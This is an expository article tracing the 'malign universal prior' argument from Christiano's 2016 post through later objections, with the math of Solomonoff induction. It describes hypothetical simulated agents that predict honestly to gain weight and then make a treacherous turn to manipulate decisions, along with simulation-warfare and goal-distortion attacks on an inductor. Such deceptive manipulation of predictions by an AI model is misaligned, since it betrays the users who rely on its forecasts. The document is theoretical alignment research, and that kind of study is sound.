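# The argument that the universal prior is malign: its development from 2016 to today

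## The universal prior and the question asked about it

The universal prior is a probability distribution over strings of symbols that gives a string more probability the shorter the computer programs that print it. Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964 as a general answer to the problem of induction, the question of how past observations can justify a prediction. Predicting with the universal prior is called Solomonoff induction. No computer can carry it out exactly, so theorists mostly treat it as an ideal. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, links a recent revival of interest to researchers who hope the method will help explain why deep learning works.

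Since 2016, AI alignment researchers, who study how to build AI systems that pursue the aims people intend, have also disagreed about whether the universal prior is malign. They call a prior malign if agents whose aims differ from the user's steer its predictions in the cases that matter.

### Programs, lengths and weights

In Bayesian statistics a prior is the probability a person gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. Solomonoff's hypotheses are programs. Suppose the data are a string of bits, and fix a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. This reference machine works as a programming language, and the description length of a program is the number of bits it takes to write the program in that language. A program's weight is 2 to the minus its length, so each extra bit halves it. The prior probability of a string $x$ is then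 the sum, as Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, writes it,

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $U$ is the reference machine, $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$, and the sum runs over the programs whose output begins with $x$. (It counts only minimal programs, those with no shorter opening segment that already prints $x$. Otherwise adding junk to the end of a program would count as a new hypothesis.)

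Each program's weight is the probability that a sequence of coin flips, fed to the machine as input, begins with that program. For a particular ten-bit program, this probability is $2^{-10}$, or 1 in 1024. So $M(x)$ is the probability that a machine running random code prints something that starts with $x$.

To predict the next bit, the inductor (whoever or whatever is doing the predicting) compares the two possible continuations:

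$$P(\text{next bit is }1) = \frac{M(x1)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}$$

Suppose only two programs fit the data so far, one 100 bits long and the other 110. The odds between them are $2^{-100}$ to $2^{-110}$, or 1024 to 1 in favour of the shorter. The odds stay at 1024 to 1 for as long as both programs keep matching the data. If the short program then prints 0 and the long one prints 1, the inductor gives 0 a probability of 1024/1025, about 99.9%, and gives 1 the remaining 0.1%. If the next bit is 1, the short program is ruled out, the long one holds all the weight, and the inductor predicts whatever the long program prints from then on.

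The number of programs matters as well as their length. If 1024 programs of 110 bits had fitted the data and printed 1, their combined weight would have matched that of the single 100-bit program, and the inductor's odds would have been even. But length has a greater effect. A program that is ten bits shorter has about a thousand times the weight, twenty bits a million times, and thirty bits a billion times, which is why people in the debate state nearly everything in bits.

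### What the guarantee covers

Solomonoff induction has a strong guarantee on its total error, where the error at each step is the probability it gave to the wrong bit. If a program of $k$ bits generates the data, the errors over the whole infinite sequence sum to at most $k \ln 2$ plus a constant. For a 1000-bit program, that is about 693 plus the constant. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) restates this result as the starting point for its own.

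The source's own program fits the data forever, so its contribution alone keeps $M(x)$ from falling below roughly $2^{-k}$, however long $x$ grows. The product of the probabilities that the inductor gave to the bits that actually came is at least $M(x)$, so it stays above the same floor. Taking negative logarithms turns this product into a sum of at most about $k \ln 2$. Each term $-\ln p$ in the sum is at least $1-p$, the error at that step, so the total error is also at most about $k \ln 2$.

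A similar bound holds when the source is random, provided some program can compute its probabilities. The expected total squared distance between the inductor's probabilities and the true ones is then at most $\ln 2$ times the source's description length. Hutter adds that no other reasonable prior can improve on this by more than a constant.

But the bound limits the inductor's total error over all time without limiting when the errors occur. Hutter writes that, after a given number of observations, total bounds "give no guarantee on the next instance". His example is a sequence of all ones. After $n$ ones, the inductor gives a 0 a probability of about $2^{-K(n)}$, where $K(n)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the number $n$, because a program for "$n$ ones, then a zero" needs little more than a way to specify $n$. A typical number near a million takes 20 bits or more to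 specify, but $2^{20}$, which is also near a million, takes far fewer. So the probability of a 0 generally falls as $n$ grows but jumps at round numbers such as $2^{20}$, and its sum over all $n$ is still finite.

The theorem also weights all errors equally, so a wrong prediction of an unimportant bit counts as much as a wrong prediction on which someone has bet a fortune. Critics of the malignity argument later based an objection on the bound, and how far that objection applies depends on this equal weighting.

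The guarantee is weaker still for an inductor who cares about only some of the bits. Suppose a stream alternates between films and one-bit labels that record whether the film is in colour. The rule for the labels is simple, but the films are not, and the $k$ in the bound is the length of a program for the entire stream, films included. Bauwens and Kuznetsov studied the errors on the rule-governed bits alone. They found that the sum of the squared errors is finite, but that for some rules the sum of the errors themselves has no upper limit and grows at least nearly as fast as the logarithm of the number of bits. The individual errors still tend to zero, but the simplicity of the part one cares about does not guarantee a finite total error on it.

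### Time, language and computability

The formula for $M(x)$ weights each program by its length, regardless of how long it runs. A 200-bit program that computes for a trillion years before each bit of output has the same weight as a 200-bit program that outputs each bit immediately. Short programs can do enormous amounts of computation, since a few lines of code can apply a simple rule indefinitely. A program may therefore simulate a whole universe from its first moment to print a few seconds of video, without any reduction in its weight.

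The prior depends on the reference machine. Any universal machine can run a translator for any other, so switching machines changes the description length of a string by at most the length of the translator, which is the same for every string. This result, the invariance theorem, is the usual reason for not worrying about which machine to pick, but it is less reassuring when the constant is large. According to *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, a constant of $c$ bits can change the relative weight of a hypothesis by a factor of up to $4^c$. The guarantee keeps its form, but its constants may be large. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) states that a bad enough choice of machine can make the error bound arbitrarily large. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes the choice of machine as a long-standing open question with no answer in sight.

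According to Sterkenburg, invariance establishes that for any two fixed machines, the description lengths per bit of data converge as the data grow. But if the data are fixed first and the machines chosen afterwards, the difference between the two lengths can be arbitrarily large, because one can always design a machine with a very short instruction for printing a chosen string. In the example above, a language in which the 110-bit program takes 90 bits and the other still takes 100 changes the odds from 1024 to 1 against the first program to 1024 to 1 in its favour. Much of the later dispute is about differences of this size, which most theorems in the field absorb into the constant.

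Finally, nobody can compute the prior. Evaluating the sum requires knowing, for every program, whether it will ever print $x$, and no general procedure can determine that. One can approximate $M(x)$ from below by running all programs in parallel and adding each one's weight when it prints $x$, but one never learns how much weight is still missing. The predictions are harder to approximate, since each is a ratio of two such numbers. Sterkenburg gives a proof that no procedure can approximate them steadily from below. The estimates may rise and fall before they settle, and there is no way to tell when they have settled.

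No cleverer definition could make the universal prior computable, because any method that learns every computable sequence must be uncomputable. The argument goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by computing the predictor's probabilities for the next bit at each step and choosing a bit with probability at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. A real inductor can therefore only approximate the universal prior or reason about it, and whether the malignity argument survives that restriction is a separate dispute.

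### The intended generator

Suppose someone records a camera feed as a long string of bits, conditions the universal prior on it, and uses the result to predict what the camera will show next. This person hopes to find the intended generator, a program that combines the true laws of physics with a rule that locates the data stream in the world those laws produce.

Hutter's *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009) formalizes this, using a video camera as the observer to avoid modeling a human. One program, $q$, prints the history of a universe. A second program, $s$, takes that history as input and prints what the camera records, so $s$ must specify the camera's position and orientation and how it turns light into bits. The best theory is the pair with the smallest total length, $\ell(q)+\ell(s)$, among those that reproduce the past recording exactly.

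The second term is needed because a program that generates every possible universe is very short, and would be preferred to any physical theory if only $q$ counted. But that program predicts nothing until $s$ picks out one universe, and picking out a universe with no laws of its own can take as many bits as writing it down in full.

*A Complete Theory of Everything* also gives some rule-of-thumb estimates. The standard model of particle physics plus gravity might take ten pages of C code, about 20,000 bytes or 160,000 bits, and the shortest program might be a tenth of that. Specifying a location seems to take far fewer bits. If the program sorts all the stars that have ever existed by date of creation, the Sun's place in the list takes about 75 bits. Picking out the Earth among eight planets takes 3 more, and picking out one person among seven billion takes another 33.

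That makes 111 bits, which is almost certainly too few to specify a camera. The figures cover only positions in lists, and a program can make the lists only if it already contains code that recognises a star, a planet or a person in the raw state of a simulated universe. Coordinates in space and time would avoid the lists but take somewhat more bits. The sensor and the file format also require bits. So do random events, but any program that reproduces the recording exactly has to encode those that show up in it.

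Leon Lang makes the same point about location in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*. We see only a small part of the universe for a short time, so a hypothesis has to generate one observer's precise observations, which requires describing where and when that observer is. Lang sees a further difficulty when the observer is human. A camera feed is already a string of symbols, but nobody knows how to turn conscious experience into one.

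The intended generator is one of infinitely many programs that print the same recording. Another stores the recording as a table and then prints zeros. If the recording can't be compressed, this program is about as long as the recording itself. A third has the right physics but a slightly different $s$, which switches to a second camera next Tuesday. Others simulate a universe nothing like ours, in which something happens to emit the same bits. The error bound holds whichever program has the most weight at a given moment, because it constrains only the inductor's predictions, not which program they come from.

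In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked which programs get the most weight when the data are a feed of this kind and people use the predictions to make important decisions. He answered that the largest share probably goes to short programs that simulate other universes. In these universes, intelligent agents evolve, work out how a program might read bits from their world, and send out predictions of data like ours for it to read. He thought most such agents would predict accurately until we relied on them, and would then distort a prediction to influence a decision they cared about.

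## Christiano's 2016 argument, step by step

Christiano published this argument in November 2016 as a blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?* The post contains no theorems, and he offers most of its numbers as guesses. He asks what an inductor with unlimited computing resources would come to believe. In his example, people build a camera for an AI in 2020, and economically significant decisions depend on the predictions.

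The argument has seven premises:

1. The natural description of a camera feed takes many bits, so there is room for a shorter description of some other kind.
2. Very small programs produce universes in which agents with preferences evolve.
3. Some civilisations in those universes try to control the universal prior.
4. They work out the simplest ways a program could read a string out of their universe, and write their message there.
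5. The message imitates the data streams that people feed into important decisions made with the universal prior.
6. No program of similar length does the same thing without agents.
7. After predicting well for long enough to gain weight, the agents predict falsely in order to influence a decision.

The first six would give these agents most of the weight behind an important prediction, and the seventh would make the prior malign. Christiano thought that such programs clearly make up part of the prior, and that they are probably the largest part, perhaps by far, whenever someone uses the prior for a meaningful decision.

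The idea had predecessors. Christiano's *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011) discusses defining a person mathematically through the shortest program that reproduces their behaviour, and how outside agents might simulate the person to shape the result. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, a wiki page that Eliezer Yudkowsky last edited in March 2016, describes a superintelligence that runs many copies of someone else's AI, so that the AI's best explanation of its inputs is that it is one of the copies. Yudkowsky credits Christiano with the observation and Rolf Nelson with a less general version. Christiano replied in the comments that many people had seen the issue clearly before he wrote about it. In Yudkowsky's version, the AI has to think about distant superintelligences before they can affect it, whereas in the 2016 argument an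 inductor is exposed simply by using the universal prior, because the agents are already inside some of its hypotheses.

### The cost of describing a camera

In his first premise, Christiano points out, like Hutter, that the intended generator has to single out one sensor in a whole universe. He adds that, from the standpoint of fundamental physics, a camera's bits are not a natural thing to read, so the program also has to account for how the camera works and moves through space.

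Christiano gives no figure for the total, saying only that it is much smaller than the length of existing compression algorithms and large enough to leave room for improvement. Hutter's rough count of 111 bits for locating one person suggests the scale. This premise is the least disputed of the seven, but it shows only that a shorter program could exist.

### Small programs with agents in them

Christiano calls the agents consequentialists, by which he means agents that act to satisfy their preferences, not followers of an ethical theory. He thinks specifying one takes very few bits, because the program can describe a huge universe with simple laws and run it for a very long time, without describing the agent itself. Life will quite likely appear somewhere and, if conditions allow, spread, until consequentialists eventually control most of that universe. The long running time doesn't reduce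 the program's weight in the prior.

Christiano guesses that Turing machines with only two to four states can probably implement rich universes hospitable to life, and that other simple models of computation do about as well. A Turing machine follows a table that gives, for each state and each symbol it might read, the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. With one tape and two symbols, a machine of $n$ states has $2n$ entries with $4n$ possible values each, so there are $(4n)^{2n}$ possible tables. That comes to 4096 tables for two states (12 bits to specify one), about 3 million for three (about 22 bits) and about 4.3 billion for four (32 bits).

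Nobody has found life in a machine of this size. Some very short rules can carry out any computation if someone sets up the right starting pattern, but Christiano needs the stronger claim that life can arise from a simple start without help. Our universe, the only one we know to be inhabited, may also require a much longer program. By Hutter's rule of thumb, the shortest program for our physics might take 16,000 bits.

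If every inhabited universe took thousands of bits to specify, the bit counts in the argument would no longer be small, but the argument wouldn't necessarily fail. The intended generator also has to specify an inhabited universe, namely ours, so much of that description length would count against both sides. The consequentialists gain from this premise to the extent that some inhabited universes are simpler than ours.

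### Why a civilisation would try

A program's simulated inhabitants can influence the universal prior without sending a signal between universes, because what the program prints can depend on what they do. If they put a 1 where the program reads its output, the program prints a 1, and the inductor assigns 1 a higher probability than it otherwise would have.

A civilisation that discovers that its own physics is simple can work out that its behaviour contributes noticeably to the universal prior, and that it can therefore influence anyone who uses the prior to make decisions. If it cares about what happens in other universes, it has a reason to use that influence. Christiano adds that many consequentialists might need very few resources to do this, and that they would have plenty of time beforehand to simulate other civilisations and find out how much they stood to gain.

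Christiano relied on a lower bound for the probability that a civilisation would take up the project, without claiming to know what it would do. We can study our own civilisation from the inside, and for anything it has a plausible motive to do, there is a non-negligible probability that it will do it. Since the comparison is in bits, even a small probability adds few of them. A strategy that civilisations follow with probability 1/1000 adds only about 10 bits, because if a thousand equally short programs each produce a civilisation and one of those civilisations takes up the project, its program has a thousandth of the group's weight. Christiano thought the real probability was much higher than 1/1000, and asked readers to grant only that the strategy is "not totally crazy".

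This is a loose argument for the premise. Three independent choices at 1/1000 each would lower the consequentialists' weight by 30 bits. Christiano estimates their total weight at only 20 to 30 bits below certainty, which leaves room for one unlikely choice of this kind, or perhaps two.

### Finding the output channel

A program that simulates a universe also needs an output channel, a rule for reading a string out of that universe. Christiano imagines the channel as a sequence of locations in space and time and a code for turning what is there into bits. In a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change by the same local rule, the channel might be a single cell that the program checks at regular intervals.

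The inhabitants have to guess the channel. First they complete their physics, including the initial conditions of their universe, which Christiano thinks humans will likely do within the next billion years. Then they compare many formal languages and find those in which their universe has a short description, since inductors that use those languages give it the most weight. Finally they ask how someone would extract bits from a universe like theirs, and rank the methods by simplicity. If their universe is a cellular automaton that began with a single non-zero cell, one very simple method is to read the cell at that location.

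They don't have to settle on one guess. They can write to many channels at once, concentrate on those they control best and, where two channels conflict, choose between them at random in proportion to their weights. Christiano concludes that whoever set up the simulation has no need to signal anything, and that leaving the inhabitants to guess works better. Nor must they give up much of their own universe, since they only have to influence the few regions that are simplest to describe. (He remarks that such regions might acquire a "pseudo-spiritual significance".)

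For example, suppose a universe has 1024 output channels that each take 10 bits to specify, and its inhabitants manage to write the same message to 256 of them. Together, the programs that print the message then have a quarter of the universe's weight, so choosing a channel reduces the weight by only 2 bits. By contrast, the people who built our camera put it where it was useful to them, and a program may need more than a hundred bits to locate it.

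Christiano's only worked example is the cellular automaton, and he concedes that most cases will be much more complicated. He calls the matter "basically a non-issue" without estimating how many bits the simplest controllable channels take or what fraction of them a civilisation could reach. The premise is a claim of plausibility, supported by one example. The sharpest objection to the argument, raised against this premise in 2021, is that inhabitants can learn nothing about how their program's output works.

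### What they write: p, q and the anthropic update

The civilisation must also decide what to write. Let $p$ be the universal prior in some language. Christiano considers every place in the multiverse (the whole collection of universes) where a civilisation uses $p$ to do something important. He defines $q$ as the distribution over the sequences that people in these places feed into their decisions, weighted by the importance of the decisions. The consequentialists aim to write sequences drawn from $q$.

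Christiano describes the consequentialists' procedure in a passage that *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) quotes. They search the universes they care about for places where someone relies on the universal prior for an important decision. They prefer places where the user's version of the prior gives high probability to their own universe, because they have the most influence there. They weight each place by roughly its importance to them multiplied by the share of the prior that falls on their universe and their channel. They then pick a place at random according to these weights and write out the bits they expect its users to observe, which will probably require running simulations.

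This selection gives the consequentialists an advantage that Christiano calls the anthropic update. The intended generator has to single out one camera from everything in its universe, important or not, while the consequentialists choose only among streams that matter. If one stream in a trillion feeds an important decision made with $p$, ignoring the rest saves them about 40 bits. They save more by ignoring users whose language makes the consequentialists' universe complicated, a step Mark Xu kept in his 2020 restatement, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

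### Why their share grows

Christiano's one mathematical argument concerns what happens as data arrive. The log score of a prediction is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If the data $x$ really come from $q$, then no predictor $r$ has a better average log score than $q$ itself. The difference between the two averages is

$$D(q\,\|\,r)=\sum_x q(x)\log_2\frac{q(x)}{r(x)}\;\ge\;0$$

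and it is zero only when $r$ and $q$ agree. The proof uses the fact that $\ln y \le y-1$ for every positive $y$. Putting $r(x)/q(x)$ in place of $y$ and averaging over $q$ shows that $r$'s average advantage in log score can't exceed zero.

When an inductor conditions on data, it multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave the data. Suppose the consequentialist part of the prior predicts exactly as $q$ does, and let $r$ be the combined prediction of everything else. Conditioning on data $x$ then multiplies the odds of the consequentialist part against the rest by $q(x)/r(x)$. Averaged over all the places where people use $p$ for important decisions, the logarithm of this factor is $D(q\,\|\,r)$, which is never negative. The same holds for each further batch of data, so the consequentialists' log odds do not fall on average.

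How far the consequentialists have to rise depends on their initial weight. Christiano finds it plausible that this weight is "in excess of 1/million or 1/billion", which is at most 20 to 30 bits below certainty, and calls this an absurdly high number. The figure covers all such programs together, so no single one has to be that short. It also applies only after setting aside the cases in which $p$ does nothing interesting, such as programs that print only zeros. He doesn't derive the number from the earlier steps. If taking up the project uses 10 bits, 10 to 20 remain for the universe and the output channel, which is about the length of a two-state or three-state machine on the count above.

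### What "on average" leaves open

The consequentialists' gain is an average over places, but any particular inductor is in only one of them. Suppose the next bit is 1 in nine places out of ten and 0 in the tenth. The consequentialists can't tell which place they are predicting for, so they give 1 a probability of 90%, while everything else in the prior gives it 50%. Their odds rise by a factor of 1.8 in the nine places and fall by a factor of 5 in the tenth. The average gain is about half a bit, but an inductor in the tenth place has good reason to give them less weight.

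If the consequentialists start with weight $w$, then $p(x)$ is always at least $w\,q(x)$, because they are part of $p$. Their log weight therefore can't grow by more than $\log_2(1/w)$ on average. For a weight of one in a billion, this limit is about 30 bits, which would take them from a billionth of the prior to all of it. The log-score argument guarantees only that their log weight doesn't fall on average, so it may grow by far less than the limit.

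Whether they do depends on how the prior treats important streams directly. Suppose the intended generator of our camera feed takes 200 bits, the consequentialists start at 30 bits, and $q$ is spread evenly over $2^{100}$ important streams. The consequentialists need another 100 bits to reach our stream, for a total of 130. They beat the intended generator by 70 bits, or odds of about $10^{21}$ to 1. But if there are $2^{180}$ important streams, their total is 210 bits and they lose by about a thousand to one. The consequentialists' 30 bits therefore can't be compared directly with the length of the intended generator, because they cover the whole of $q$, whose weight is divided among all the important streams.

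The same inequality gives a general condition. Let $c$ be the combined initial weight of the intended generators of all important streams. Once the data have singled out one stream, the consequentialists' log odds relative to its intended generator average at least $\log_2(w/c)$, so their average log odds are positive whenever $w$ is larger than $c$. In the first example $c$ is $2^{-100}$, far smaller than $w$, and in the second it is $2^{-20}$, about a thousand times $w$.

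It is reasonable to think that $c$ is tiny, since very few short programs describe a camera that somebody relies on when using $p$ to make an important decision. But this is a judgement about two unknown quantities, and $q$ having the best average log score doesn't settle it.

The inequality also applies to $q$ itself, but a civilisation has only an estimate of $q$. If its estimate gives the true stream a thousandth of the probability that $q$ does, the civilisation loses about 10 bits. There is also no single $q$ for all civilisations to estimate, because they can influence different users and disagree about which decisions are important. Christiano acknowledges that the weighting is complicated and says he is simplifying. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises the more basic difficulty that nobody in a computable universe can use $p$ exactly. A civilisation that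 searches computable universes for users of $p$ will therefore find at best users of something similar.

### The competition

Even if the consequentialists beat the intended generator, some other program might beat them both. Christiano thinks this is unlikely. If the consequentialist part takes only a few tens of bits, a rival program has to be at least that simple. It also has to make the anthropic update, or it will waste most of its weight on streams that nobody uses.

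The obvious candidate is a program that makes the update without any agents. It would take $p$, restrict it to the streams that feed important decisions made with $p$, and print one of them. It would have the consequentialists' advantage but no goals, so if it were shorter than their program, the prior could be strange without being malign.

Christiano answers that this program has to contain a description of $p$, and that specifying $p$ within $p$ is typically much harder than specifying consequentialists. Describing $p$ in its own language requires writing an interpreter, a program that can run any other program in the language. He says that even simple interpreters are far more complicated than the simplest universes one can write in the same language. The consequentialists don't need an interpreter in their source code, because they can infer $p$ from the languages in which their physics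 is short and then build whatever machinery they need inside their universe. This takes time but doesn't make the program longer.

This gives a reason for the premise but doesn't measure the program lengths. We can write an interpreter and count its bits, but nobody knows the length of the shortest program for an inhabited universe, so the comparison depends on the earlier guess about machines with two to four states. It also depends on the language. If a language had a five-bit command for running other programs in that language, the interpreter would add very little length, and the competing program without agents would mainly have to define what counts as an important decision. Christiano's claim is about typical simple languages, and an inductor who wanted to avoid the consequentialists might choose an atypical one.

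### The treacherous turn

If the consequentialists only ever predicted well, an inductor would still make good forecasts, even though its hypotheses would be odd. Christiano suspects that some of them would "play it straight" and predict accurately forever. But he expects most to have an agenda and to make a treacherous turn at some point, distorting their predictions to influence a decision even though this would reduce their weight.

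How much weight the consequentialists lose by skewing a prediction depends on how strongly the outcome can contradict it. Suppose an event has an even chance of happening and a rival hypothesis correctly assigns it 50%, but the consequentialists give it 90% because they want people to count on it. If it happens, their odds against the rival rise by a factor of 1.8, and if it doesn't, their odds fall by a factor of 5. On average they lose about three-quarters of a bit. With a lead of a million to one, or 20 bits, they could do this about 27 times before the rival drew level. If they instead predict with certainty something that then fails to happen, they lose all their weight at once. That may still be worthwhile for them if the decision it influences can't be reversed. The error bound on Solomonoff induction doesn't prevent this, because it limits the total number of bad predictions and one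 may be enough.

Christiano offers this premise as a judgement about how most agents would behave. It has some support, because the consequentialists gained their weight by spending resources on writing to output channels, and a civilisation that does this presumably wants something in return. Civilisations that reach this stage are therefore more likely than most to have an agenda, but their agendas may differ. Two civilisations that want opposite decisions from the same user would push the prediction in opposite directions, and how far the user is misled would then depend on their relative weights.

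## First clarifications and objections, 2017 to early 2020

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, an early follow-up to Christiano's post, accepts his conclusion and considers several ways to repair the inductor, but finds a problem with nearly all of them. It came out of conversations with Christiano and others, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017) listed it as new research in its March newsletter.

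### Attempts to repair the inductor

In the post's example, people give an inductor a string of bits $x$ from a sensor and ask it to predict the next bits, which a person in a sealed room will produce after thinking for a year. The prediction gives them the answer a year early, but they can't check it until the year is over. This helps an agent that plans to predict accurately until an important question comes up and then give a false answer.

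The original problem is that a Solomonoff inductor can't make the anthropic update itself. According to the post, large convolutional neural networks share this problem. Such a network applies the same small set of weights at every position in a grid, so it can run a cellular automaton like Conway's Game of Life, including any life that might arise in it.

One possible repair is a naturalized inductor, which treats itself as a physical object in the world. It predicts what the inductors that have received exactly the string $x$ will see next, since it might be any of them. It would then make the anthropic update itself, so the consequentialists would lose the advantage they had from making it.

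But aliens could build naturalized inductors that outnumber the real one. They could spend part of their resources guessing $x$, then feed their inductors $x$ followed by a message that would manipulate us. If there are 999 of these for every real inductor, an inductor that counts them all equally gives the aliens' message a probability of 99.9%. The post calls this simulation warfare. The aliens no longer need to live in a universe with a shorter program than ours, as long as they guess $x$ well and build many copies.

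If the inductor tried to dismiss the copies as unreal, the aliens could use real planets instead. In their spare galaxies, they could set up "zoos", which are planets much like those where life evolves naturally, and use nanobots to alter what the person in the sealed room says. The inductor would then be right to think that most physical Earths receive the aliens' message.

Each natural Earth has more influence over the rest of the universe than a zoo does, so an inductor could weight each copy by its importance. In the example above, the genuine inductor would need 999 times the weight of an alien one to make the odds even. But the designers would have to know beforehand which parts of the universe matter. If their measure of importance overrated some worthless region of space, the aliens could give the zoos access to that region and gain the extra weight. The post expresses pessimism about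 getting the measure right before one can do induction, and reports that Christiano was pessimistic too.

A commenter replied that nobody has to design the measure by hand, because an agent with the right goals would act as though it were on the Earth where its actions matter most. But if the agent infers its goals by watching a person, a method known as inverse reinforcement learning, aliens who can distort its predictions about that person can also distort its goals.

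The same commenter suggested a two-stage approach. The first stage would give the correct hypothesis a weight comparable to that of the malicious ones. Designers could let hypotheses refer to the agent's own source code using few bits, so that "find the place where this code exists" would be a short way to locate the data stream. They could also supply the laws of physics and the bridge rules, which link a description of the world to one observer's data. In the second stage, the agent would learn the person's goals only from the periods on which its remaining hypotheses agree. Malicious hypotheses must agree with the correct one most of the time, because they lose weight whenever the agent observes a difference. They could still delay the first difference until late, so a long period of passive observation would not protect against them. The procedure would recover only instrumental goals,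 things the person wants in the near term as means to something else.

The last repair in the post is to penalise computation with a speed prior, which gives less weight to programs that run for a long time. A hypothesis about a zoo seems to require computing a large surrounding universe. But according to the post, the penalty probably wouldn't help, because a program can reason about the surroundings without simulating them. It might work out that Earth is probably in a zoo and predict accordingly, and it could be both short and fast. A reader objected that the program would still have to simulate the aliens to learn what message they had chosen. The reader also couldn't see how an Earth that aliens control could get more weight than one they leave alone, unless there were many controlled Earths and their weights added up.

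Christiano thought a neural network without weight sharing was probably safe. Every step of its computation needs its own parameters, so a few bits can't encode a long simulation. This protection comes from giving up the ability of short programs to do unlimited computation, which is what makes the universal prior so general. None of the proposals specified an algorithm.

### X4vier's objections and Christiano's replies

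Three later posts returned to the argument itself: *Weak arguments against the universal prior being malign* by the user X4vier (June 2018), *Clarifying Consequentialists in the Solomonoff Prior* by Vlad Mikulik (July 2018), and *Clarifying The Malignity of the Universal Prior: The Lexical Update* by the user interstice (January 2020). *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of posts on the forum LessWrong, lists all three.

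X4vier objected that the simulated agents would have to use an unnatural output channel, because the simplest channels start at the beginning of time, long before a universe has any inhabitants to write to them. Christiano answered that the intended generator has the same problem, since cameras did not exist at the beginning of time either. He argued that the relevant comparison is between the simplest channel that a civilisation can control and "the bits that go into this camera", and he found it hard to see how the camera channel could be simpler. He thought the same held for agents that receive inputs as well as producing outputs, though he had considered that case less.

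X4vier agreed that both sides need bits to specify a channel, but pointed out that the argument then needs a large asymmetry between them. Locating the camera accounts for nearly all the length of the intended generator, so a civilisation that needed as many bits to specify its own channel would gain nothing. Christiano replied that the civilisation has two advantages described in his 2016 post, its free choice of channel and the anthropic update. He added that the best honest competitor is probably something like "find important strings that someone is trying to predict with the universal prior", rather than physics plus a camera's location, and that it could compete only if it expressed this in very few bits.

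X4vier also doubted that the project was worth the resources it would take. A civilisation would have to simulate all kinds of universes to find out where in the multiverse people use the universal prior to make important decisions. It might also have to simulate its own universe to find the likely output channels. It could instead use those resources for things it values directly, such as simulating happy copies of its members.

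Christiano first answered that the computations take fairly few resources in total, and that a civilisation can run them once and broadcast the result over many channels. When X4vier pressed the point, he admitted that he had been thinking only of the resources needed to keep up with the data stream, and that his 2016 post hadn't argued for the rest. He still thought the search was easy enough. Some civilisations might find it hard to work out a simple model of their own physics, but he said that a 90% failure rate hardly matters, since it loses only about 3.3 bits, unless many separate obstacles each stop 90% of them.

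Christiano was more worried about data that can be predicted well only by simulating our history exactly. Such simulations require a lot of computation, and a civilisation that settles for a coarser one will predict real data less well than the intended generator does. If the coarser simulation lost one bit of log score per hour of recording, a consequentialist lead of 70 bits would be gone within three days. Christiano conceded that the actual universal prior, conditioned on real data, might be benign for this reason.

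The concession doesn't apply to an AI that only reasons about what Solomonoff induction would predict, because that AI can't run the exact history either and so can't tell an accurate simulation from a coarse one any better than the simulators can. Christiano also thought the computation needed for an accurate simulation probably wouldn't matter in the end, because the largest universes in the prior have vastly more computing power than the others, and some of their inhabitants may care about small universes like ours. But he agreed that the question was complicated. His concession separates two claims that the 2016 post had treated as one, the first about the prior and the second about agents who reason about it.

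X4vier's last objection was that each manipulator would gain very little, because it would compete with manipulators in many other, about equally simple universes who want opposite things. Christiano replied that this can't show that the prior is benign. A newcomer gains a lot of influence when hardly anyone else manipulates the prior, so the gains become small only once manipulators hold most of the weight. The number of manipulators should therefore grow until they hold a large majority of it.

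This reply depends on how large the initial gains are. In a simple model, each manipulator's influence is its share of the total weight. The first manipulators compete only with honest programs. By the time manipulators hold 90% of the weight, the total is ten times what it was, so each new unit of weight gives a tenth as much influence. Manipulators therefore reach 90% only if the first of them gain at least ten times the value of the resources they use. If even the first would lose more than they gain, none will start and the prior stays benign, which was X4vier's point about happy copies.

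Christiano also expected the manipulators to cooperate. Civilisations in different universes can't communicate, but each can reason about what the others will do, and he thought they would use their joint influence to promote a compromise between their values. He described this as a minority view. X4vier ended the exchange by agreeing with him.

### Some strings or the whole prior

Mikulik wrote that Christiano's argument had confused him for a long time, largely, he thought, because of how it was framed. He reduced it to one premise and a conclusion. The premise is that for some strings, it takes fewer bits to specify a program that simulates a reasoner who decides to predict the string than to specify the intended generator. The conclusion is that programs containing reasoners hold most of the prior weight of those strings. This follows almost immediately from the way the prior weights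 programs, so any dispute has to be about the premise.

This claim covers only "some strings", so it is much weaker than Christiano's claim that consequentialists are probably the largest part of the prior whenever someone uses it for a meaningful decision. Mikulik doubted that consequentialists quite dominate the prior, but found it very plausible that they affect some strings.

He supported the weaker claim with a general argument. Let $S$ be the true continuation of some data that people care about, and let $S'$ be a different continuation of the same data whose intended generator is very long. A shorter program might contain a reasoner with its own goals. The prior does not penalise running time, so the reasoner can search through possible civilisations for as long as it needs, find the people who are predicting $S$, and print $S'$ to mislead them. This makes $S'$ more probable than it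 would otherwise be, provided that the reasoner and its goals can be specified in fewer bits than the intended generator of $S'$.

Such an effect can be enormous and still make no practical difference. Suppose the honest generator of $S'$ takes 1000 bits, the program with the reasoner takes 400, and the intended generator of $S$ takes 200. The reasoner makes $S'$ about $2^{600}$ times more probable, but an inductor still considers $S$ about $2^{200}$ times more probable than $S'$. To mislead the inductor, the reasoner's program has to be about as short as the generator of $S$.

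Mikulik read Christiano's simulated civilisations as an attempt to close that gap. A program that simulates a universe and reads a message from it needs to specify only the universe and an output channel, which takes roughly as many bits as specifying our universe and a camera. If Christiano is right, $S'$ can then be about as probable as $S$ for a wide range of strings. But reasoners who evolve in a simulated universe probably care about things other than the prior, so they won't spend unlimited time on it.

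In the comments, Mikulik added that other programs of similar length would contain reasoners who want people to predict $S$ correctly, and that he couldn't tell which side would have more weight. He still called the prior malign in such cases, because nearly all the weight would come from programs containing reasoners with their own aims. But the inductor predicts correctly if the reasoners who favour $S$ outweigh the rest, so control by reasoners doesn't imply false predictions.

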